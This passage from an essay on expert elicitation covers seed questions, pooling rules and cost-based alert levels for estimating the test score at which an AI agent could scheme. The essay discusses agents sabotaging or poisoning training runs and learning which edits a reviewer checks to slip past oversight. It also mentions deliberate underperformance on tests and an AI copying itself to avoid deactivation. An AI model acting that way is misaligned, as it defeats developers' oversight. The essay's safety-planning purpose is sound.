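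The simplest correction is to use the smaller number for N in the calibration formula. If Expert Y's ten seeds counted as five, Y's calibration score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.014 and Y's weight from 0.02% to about 3%. Y would still look overconfident, but the evidence for this would be much weaker. Calleo halved the effective number of seeds in 45 published studies, and in 44% of them more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts.

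The correction makes the scores less misleading, but it didn't improve the simulated panels' predictions. The cut-off mattered more. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With an optimised cut-off, which gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, they did little or no better than equal weights.

AI researchers have also applied the method to panels of language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they weren't best on every measure. They helped most when the panel included unreliable models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, which suggests that the weights may help less when the panel is carefully selected.

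### Seeds for a threshold nobody can observe

A panel on T needs seed questions from a closely related subject, because people's performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict their performance in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions about future results, which experts can't look up, and questions in the same format as the target. They recommend at least 15 seed questions, although the original guidance was eight to ten.

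They also give an example for when the target is new. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species for which there were no data, so the analysts wrote seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the same species. For T, the equivalent seed questions would be about AI agents that attempt sabotage in a simulated company and people who attempt it in a real one.

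| Possible seed | Example | Relevance to T | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased evaluation result | A tested model's unpublished SAD-mini score | Low | Some experts may know the answer |
| Human baseline | The share of planted flaws that engineers catch in code review | Medium | Trials are small and noisy |
| Score of a model not yet tested | The next release's score on Test A | Low | One surprise can affect every answer |
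| Supervised deception exercise | The share of sabotage attempts that get past the reviewers | High | The exercise may be unrealistic |

**Unreleased evaluation results** are the easiest to obtain, since the developer already has them. But the developer's staff may have seen them, which would give them an unfair advantage on the seed questions and therefore too much influence over T. Questions based on these results also mostly test whether an expert knows how models perform on a benchmark.

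**Human baselines** are useful because T can depend on human performance. In the data-poisoning scenario, it depends heavily on how often an engineer reads a corrupted edit and misses the problem. A company can measure something similar by having staff plant harmless flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. The results don't depend on the latest model, so a surprise in AI progress won't affect them. But each baseline needs enough trials. If reviewers catch six flaws out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%, and an expert could be given less weight because of chance.

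**Scores of models not yet tested** can't leak, and they may be known within months. But they test skill at forecasting AI progress, and T is defined so that progress doesn't change it. They are also the seeds most likely to be correlated, so ten scores from one new model may give only as much information as two or three independent seeds.

**Supervised deception exercises** come closest to the target because they connect an agent's ability with its success. A seed could be a miniature version of T. Suppose twelve models with different scores on Test A each attempt the same task 200 times. The analyst fits a curve to the results and finds the score at which success reaches 50%. Experts who haven't seen the results then give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for that score, as they do for T.

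Experts who tend to expect low thresholds will score better on these miniature thresholds. The analyst can find a task's threshold only if some existing model succeeds at the task at least half the time, so the organisers have to discard the other tasks. The remaining seeds all have thresholds within reach of today's models. The organisers should choose the tasks before they see any results and report how many they discarded.

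A reasonable set of seed questions might have eight deception exercises, five human baselines and two or three unreleased scores, spread over as many models and review teams as possible. One or two specialists should check the questions beforehand, but they can't join the panel after seeing them, which is a significant loss in a field this small.

The order of the questions also matters. Hanea and Nane allow analysts to show experts their seed results before the target questions. For T, this would show experts current scores just before they answer, which could bias their estimates. Experts should answer the question about T first and see the answers to the seed questions only after everyone has finished.

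### Whether the skill carries over

Cooke and Goossens say the key question about seeds is whether performance on them is relevant to the target. The 33 studies can't settle this because nobody later observed the true values of their targets. Colson and Cooke reported in 2018 that such values were later observed in only two of the 45 earlier studies. The validation record therefore shows that performance on some seeds predicts performance on other seeds from the same study, but analysts have to assume that it also predicts performance on the target.

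That step is small in the Great Lakes study, where an expert who can estimate this year's fish catch probably has some idea what it would have been without invasive species. It is much larger for T. An expert needs to know about benchmarks and trends to predict that a model will score 85%, but needs to know about oversight, sabotage and what the test leaves out to judge whether a model with that score could corrupt a training run unnoticed.

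One part of the skill may carry over, since someone who gives intervals that are too narrow for benchmark scores will probably do the same for T. But even this is uncertain, because skill on one kind of probability question doesn't always extend to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities appeared to be worse at judging the dependence between those quantities.

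In the invented SHELF panel, the analyst could change the result more than threefold just by choosing different seeds. The panel's average chance that a score of 50 is enough to scheme was 15%, but Expert A, the evaluation researcher, gave 9%, while B and D, who work on security and code review, gave 37% and 25%. If the seeds are about benchmark scores, A may get almost all the weight, and the panel's answer falls to 9%. If they are about how often reviewers catch planted flaws, B and D may share the weight, and the answer rises to about 31%.

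Cooke and Goossens also ask when expert judgement is appropriate. It suits a question such as how toxic a substance is to humans, because scientists have measured its toxicity in other species, but not a question about the wishes of a god, for which there are no relevant measurements. T is closer to toxicity, with deception exercises in place of animal tests. But toxicologists can compare animal results with known human poisonings, whereas successful scheming in a real company would leave few known cases.

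The organisers can test part of this gap by calculating weights from the questions about benchmark scores and checking whether they beat equal weights on the deception exercises. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together, because with a random split the same surprise affects both the questions that set the weights and the questions that test them. A panel of five is too small for a clear answer, so it would be better to try this first with a few dozen researchers, not all of whom will join the panel. Even a good result would show only that the skill carries over from benchmarks to simulations, and nobody can yet test whether it carries over from simulations to real deployments.

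### What to do if it doesn't

The panel should agree on a rule for choosing weights before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, people will be tempted to choose whichever weights give the threshold they prefer. The rule could be, for example, to use performance weights only if they beat equal weights on a kind of seed question that wasn't used to set them.

If the weights fail this test, equal weights are a reasonable alternative. Averaging cancels out much of the experts' overconfidence. In the 33 studies, the lowest calibration score for an equal-weighted average was about 0.04, while most individual experts scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke suggest that a study might switch to equal weights if performance weights perform better in-sample but worse out of sample.

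If the weights pass, it would still be wise to leave out the optimised cut-off. Calleo's simulations support this, and it avoids giving one expert all the weight on a question where nobody has a track record. Even without a cut-off, the weights can be extremely uneven, as Expert Y found.

The seeds are useful even when they don't determine the weights. If six of 15 true values fall outside an expert's 90% intervals, readers should be suspicious of a narrow distribution for T from that expert. The organisers can also tell experts how many true values their intervals missed, without revealing the values, and let them reconsider the width of their distributions for T. The organisers should keep the original answers, because the calibration scores describe the experts before the feedback.

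Colson and Cooke (2018) argue that the classical model is the best tool for decisions with a large effect on society. The case for performance weights is weaker for a first panel on T, and the main result should probably use equal weights. The organisers can publish the performance-weighted result beside it, along with the seeds and every expert's scores. If a developer would release a model with a 9% chance of being capable enough to scheme but hold it back at 31%, the decision may depend on which seeds the analyst chose.

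## Combining disagreeing experts and setting an alert level

Even after a careful workshop, the experts may disagree widely about T, but the developer still needs to know at what score to act. Before combining the answers, the organisers should find out why they differ, because the cause may be a badly worded question, which averaging can't fix.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

| What the experts disagree about | How to check | What to do |
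|---|---|---|
| The wording | Each expert describes a case that would only just count as success | Rewrite the question and ask everyone again |
| The threat model | Each expert writes down the oversight they assumed | Ask for a separate distribution for each setting |
| What the test measures | Each expert marks the test items that a schemer would need to get right | Change the test, or compare scores with results in simulated sabotage |
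| The facts | Each expert names a result that would change their mind | Look for that result, then combine the remaining differences |

The organisers should check the wording of a question even when the experts agree. In Williams and colleagues' motor neurone disease study, all three experts overestimated the answers to two of the ten seed questions. Their estimates improved in the group meeting, after they thought more about the time period in the question.

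A disagreement about what the test measures, like the one that split the Cybench pilot, is easy to mistake for one about AI.

If the disagreement is about facts, the organisers can estimate how much a planned experiment would help. Suppose two experts' distributions for T on Test A are bell curves with a standard deviation of 8. Expert L's mean is 55 and Expert H's is 80, so L gives an 89% chance that a score of 65 is enough to scheme, and H gives 3%. The developer plans to have agents that score 65 attempt sabotage in a simulated company.

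| | Expert L | Expert H |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a score of 65 is enough, before the experiment | 89% | 3% |
| Chance that the simulated sabotage succeeds | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that 65 is enough, if the sabotage succeeds | 97% | 21% |
| Chance that 65 is enough, if the sabotage fails | 57% | 1% |

The experts are 86 points apart now. They would be 76 points apart if the sabotage succeeded and 56 if it failed, so the experiment would narrow their disagreement but not resolve it. The organisers should also check that each expert's current probability equals the average of their probabilities for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. L's answers pass this check, because 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 57% = 89%.

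### What eight weeks of discussion changed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine skilled forecasters and two domain experts, and the "concerned" participants were all domain experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

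The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

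One of the best questions the participants found was whether AI would show certain autonomous abilities in tests. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even this question was ambiguous. One condition was that the AI could avoid deactivation, and a reader asked whether that meant copying itself to several cloud providers or the much harder task of breaking into secured computing clusters.

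The groups were much closer when asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including big falls in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be. Some of the rest came from their general outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

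A panel on T may converge more than the institute's did, because the institute selected people for their disagreement and extinction by 2100 is much harder to study than T. But a one-day workshop is unlikely to change anyone's general outlook, so the organisers should plan for disagreements that remain afterwards.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging scores

There are two common ways to combine L's and H's distributions. One is to average their probabilities at each score, which statisticians call a linear pool:

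F(s) = ½ F_L(s) + ½ F_H(s)

The other is to average their scores at each probability. If Q(p) is the score below which a share p of the probability lies, then

Q(p) = ½ Q_L(p) + ½ Q_H(p)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, explains that averaging quantiles and averaging distributions give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles usually gives a narrower curve. For L and H, both methods give a mean of 67.5. Averaging the quantiles gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, a spread that doesn't reflect the experts' disagreement. Averaging the distributions gives a curve with two peaks, near 55 and 80, and a standard deviation of about 15.

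| Test A score (invented) | Expert L | Expert H | Average of the distributions | Average of the quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| 60 | 73% | 1% | 37% | 17% |
| 70 | 97% | 11% | 54% | 62% |
| 80 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 94% |

The 10% quantile is about 48 if the organisers average the distributions and about 57 if they average the quantiles. Averaging the quantiles also puts 65% of the probability between 60 and 75, though each expert puts only 26% there.

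A third method, logarithmic pooling, raises each expert's curve to the power of its weight, multiplies the curves together, and rescales the result. For L and H, it gives exactly the same curve as averaging the quantiles. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that logarithmic pooling gives more influence than linear pooling to an expert who considers an outcome very unlikely. H's near-zero probability deserves that influence if H has special evidence, such as having watched hundreds of agents that score 50 fail at sabotage, but not if H is just confident.

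Logarithmic pooling also lets a single expert rule out part of the range. Williams and colleagues explain that if any expert gives a value zero probability, so does the combined curve, and that if two experts' ranges don't overlap, there is no combined curve. When the curves are bell-shaped, the method also gives more weight to the narrower ones. That would be reasonable if confident experts were more accurate, but Hanea and colleagues found very little sign of this in their forecasting tournament.

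### The evidence on combining

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compared the two averages on seed questions from 49 studies with 516 experts. With equal weights, the average of the experts' medians missed the truth by about 1.29 times as much as the median of their averaged distributions.

This result is about medians, though, and L and H's combined median is 67.5 by either method. The two methods differ most at the low end, which matters more for an early warning. For the rest of the curve, Cooke and colleagues cite earlier findings that averaged quantiles are highly overconfident. In their example, one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals and overlaps neither.

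Other researchers disagree. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, cites work by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which averaging quantiles can give sharper and better calibrated forecasts. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between averaging distributions and averaging quantiles. Averaging distributions gives a curve that is too wide if every expert is well calibrated, while averaging quantiles can leave the result too narrow if the experts' own curves are too narrow. Most experts in past studies were poorly calibrated, so it would be risky to assume that a panel on T is any better.

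The best way to average the forecasts also depends on why the experts disagree. *Forecast combinations* cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which averaging quantiles worked best when the individual forecasts had large biases. If L and H differ because L saw a low anchor and H saw a high one, T probably lies between their estimates, and averaging the quantiles is sensible. But they may differ because L thinks an agent could learn which edits the engineer reads and H thinks the selection is random. In that case one of them is right, so T is probably near 55 or near 80, and the organisers should average the distributions.

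With a larger panel whose views are more spread out, the choice matters less. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* describes a third option that the hub tested, a trimmed average that leaves out the most extreme probabilities at each value. Here are the results for the five invented experts from the SHELF workshop:

| Method | Score with a 10% chance of being enough (invented panel) |
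|---|---|
| Average of the distributions | 45 |
| Average without the highest and lowest probability at each score | 47 |
| The curve the group agreed on | 47 |
| Average of the quantiles | 51 |

A group can also reach an answer that no averaging formula could produce. In what they describe as the first direct comparison of SHELF and performance weighting, Williams and colleagues had the same three experts estimate five quantities for a clinical trial. For two of these, the group considered published data on the existing test and settled on lower values than the experts had tended to give alone. For the other three, equal weighting gave curves with two humps. The researchers found this implausible because nobody had a reason to think that a new test might detect 80% or 100% of cases but probably not 90%. For T, two humps can make sense if they represent two accounts of how the oversight works.

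The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the formulas, because the experts gave their first answers alone, without a facilitator, and later said the extra explanation in the meeting had been useful. Even so, performance weighting gave the most accurate medians, with a squared error of 14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weighting.

No method can remove an error that all the experts share. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wilson, who found correlations of 0.67 or more between experts in 93% of the elicitation studies tested. If five experts make errors of similar size with a correlation of 0.67, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by only about 14%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent.

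For a first panel on T, the average of the distributions is the safer choice because it keeps the disagreement visible. The organisers should also publish the average of the quantiles if using it would change the decision.

### From a curve to an alert level

Suppose the developer will tighten oversight when a model's score reaches an alert level a. If a is below T, the developer pays for oversight it doesn't need yet. If a is above T, models capable enough to scheme will work under weak oversight until their scores reach a. Assume a fixed loss for each point that a is below T and another for each point that it is above.

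Now consider raising the alert level by one point. There is a probability F(a) that T is already at or below a, in which case the developer acts one point later than it should have. Otherwise, the developer avoids one point of unnecessary oversight. At the best alert level, the expected loss and the expected saving are equal:

F(a) × late cost = (1 − F(a)) × early cost

Solving for F(a) gives the quantile to use, q:

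q = early cost / (early cost + late cost)

If being a point too late is nine times as bad as being a point too early, q is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and the best alert level is the 10% quantile of T. Operations researchers use the same formula to decide how much stock a shop should order when running out costs a different amount from having stock left over.

| Late cost compared with early cost | q | Alert level, averaging L's and H's distributions | Alert level, averaging their quantiles |
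|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 times | 25% | 55 | 62 |
| 9 times | 10% | 48 | 57 |
| 19 times | 5% | 45 | 54 |
| 99 times | 1% | 39 | 49 |

The method of combining the experts' distributions matters most when being late does a lot of harm. If L is right, an alert level of 48 has about a 20% chance of being too late, while 57 has a 61% chance. If L and H are equally likely to be right and the ratio is nine, the expected loss is 37% higher at 57 than at 48.

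A developer can set different alert levels for different measures, because some are more disruptive than others. Checking the agent's logs more often takes little effort, so the ratio for it might be 99 and the alert level 39. Taking away the agent's access to training code would slow down research. If the ratio for that is 3, the alert level is 55.

The ratio is a judgement about values, so experts on AI deception have no special authority to set it. The developer has a conflict of interest because it pays for early action, while other people may suffer much of the harm from late action. A regulator or an independent board would be better placed to choose the ratio, preferably before anyone sees the panel's curve.

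Assuming a fixed loss per point is also crude. Being twenty points late may be far more than ten times as bad as being two points late, because the more capable model could do things that the weaker one couldn't. If so, the alert level should be lower than the formula gives.

If an expert gives some probability to "above the scale", the formula still works as long as q is smaller than the total probability the expert puts on the scale. If the capability needed to scheme is above the scale, the formula counts the developer's loss from acting early only up to the top of the test.

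### Error in the measured score

The alert level applies to the model's true score, but the developer has only a measurement of it. If a test has about 150 questions and the model gets half of them right, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

If the error is equally likely to go either way, the developer can include it by widening each expert's curve. The standard deviation becomes

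√(8² + 4²) ≈ 8.9

and the 10% quantile of the averaged distributions falls from 48.3 to 47.5. This is a surprisingly small change. A more familiar approach is to subtract enough to be 95% sure that the true score is below the alert level, which would take off 6.6 points. But the cost ratio already accounts for the greater harm of acting late, so the larger margin would count that harm twice.

The developer should correct fully for errors that always go in one direction. If a better scaffold would usually add five points to the score, the developer should subtract five from the alert level. If models typically gain four points between one test and the next, the developer should subtract up to four more, because a model could otherwise pass the alert level between tests without anyone knowing. In the example, these corrections reduce the alert level from 47.5 to about 38. Testing more often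 and with better scaffolds would let the developer raise the level again.

None of these corrections works for a model that deliberately underperforms, so the developer still needs separate evidence of full effort.

Outside auditors also need to be able to check the measurement. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on private tests, so third parties can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. They propose common minimum thresholds with a shared measurement procedure, and would let any company set stricter thresholds for itself.

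### Arguments against a single distribution

Lohn, who doubts that probability suits risks dominated by ignorance, suggests reporting three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it, and what the expert doesn't know. "Belief" is the evidence for the claim, and "Plausibility" is one minus the evidence against it. The probability is the evidence for the claim divided by the total evidence for and against it.

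For example, L gives a 73% chance that a score of 60 is enough. L might mean 0.73 for, 0.27 against and nothing unknown, or 0.073 for, 0.027 against and 0.9 unknown. Both give a probability of 73%, but in the second case L admits to knowing very little.

Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups. Their initial estimates differed by a factor of 250, but they could mathematically have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics could have had 0.4995 against catastrophe and 0.5 unknown, and the concerned group 0.0015 against and 0.998 unknown. They would then have disagreed only about how strong the case against catastrophe was and how much they didn't know. We can't tell whether this was so, because nobody asked them.

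Lohn recommends asking two more questions along with the probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? An elicitation form for T could easily include both.

Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two experts put the evidence for a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they treat the rest as unknown, their combined Belief is 32%. If they treat the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a common one, gives a Belief of about 4%. In the same case, Yager's rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but a panel on T reads the same dossier. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests a form of logarithmic pooling.

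The developer can't set an alert level from these numbers alone. If it acted once a score had a 10% Plausibility of being enough for scheming, it would have to act at almost any score, because ignorance alone makes a low threshold plausible. The numbers would be more useful reported alongside the alert level, to show how much of that level depends on evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a stronger objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Car insurers can use past cases, but extinction from AI has no similar cases. Physicists can relate the size of an asteroid impact to its frequency and effects, but there is no comparably reliable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as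 feelings dressed up as numbers.

They think a good track record doesn't help much, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction. A track record also can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They also don't see why combining forecasts would help when most forecasters may share the same biases.

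Much of this applies to T. Nobody has a set of known thresholds for real deployments, and the experts on a panel may well share the assumptions of a small field. But the objection is weaker here than for extinction. Researchers can test part of the question by having agents attempt sabotage in simulations, and an alert level at the 10% quantile doesn't require distinguishing a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and say that even forecasts of existential risk may be useful to companies. They object to governments using existential risk forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions. Their argument is stronger against an alert level written into law than against one a company sets for itself.

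The developer also has to choose a score or decide to ignore scores. Refusing to give a distribution leaves that judgement in place and makes it harder for others to examine.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should do more good than harm in that case too. The developer can apply both tests by keeping the two camps' estimates of T separate. With a cost ratio of nine, L's alert level is 45 and H's is 70. Both experts would leave oversight unchanged for a model that scores 40 and tighten it for one that scores 75. For a model that scores between 45 and 70, the developer can look for measures that take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if H is right, such as having the engineer read more edits.

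Reporting the camps separately also lets readers choose their own weights. If a reader gives L a 50% chance of being right, the 10% quantile is 48. It rises to 55 if that chance is 20%, and to 63 if it is 10%. Readers couldn't easily work out these quantiles from the combined curve alone.

The evidence may be too thin to support any number. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they concluded that they couldn't defend a minimum threshold and listed the missing evidence instead. A panel on T should be free to do the same.

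### A reporting template

Poor reporting is common even in fields that often use expert judgement. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 companies' submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. Experts' judgements informed 173 quantities, but only four of the assessments gave specific details of the method, such as questionnaires or transcripts.

A report on T should contain at least the following:

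| Item | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Wording | The full question, and every clarification the facilitator gave during the workshop |
| Threat models | Data poisoning by an agent that keeps notes, where an engineer reads one edit in fifty |
| Individual curves | L: median 55, 10% quantile 45. H: median 80, 10% quantile 70 |
| Pooled curve | Equal weights, averaging the distributions: median 67.5, 10% quantile 48. Averaging the quantiles: 10% quantile 57 |
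| Reasons | L: the agent could learn which edits the engineer reads. H: the selection is random, so there is nothing to learn |
| Dissent | H considers 48 far too low and would change this view if agents scoring 65 succeeded in the simulation |
| Expiry date | Six months after the workshop, or sooner if the test, the agent's access or the review of edits changes |

The individual curves should show each expert's answers from before and after the discussion, so readers can see who changed their estimates. The alert level and the cost ratio should go in a separate document, signed by whoever chose them, because the panel estimated only T.

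If the expiry date passes before a new panel has met, the old alert level should stay in force, and the developer should not raise it until the new panel has reported. Otherwise, a developer could escape an inconvenient alert level by letting it expire.
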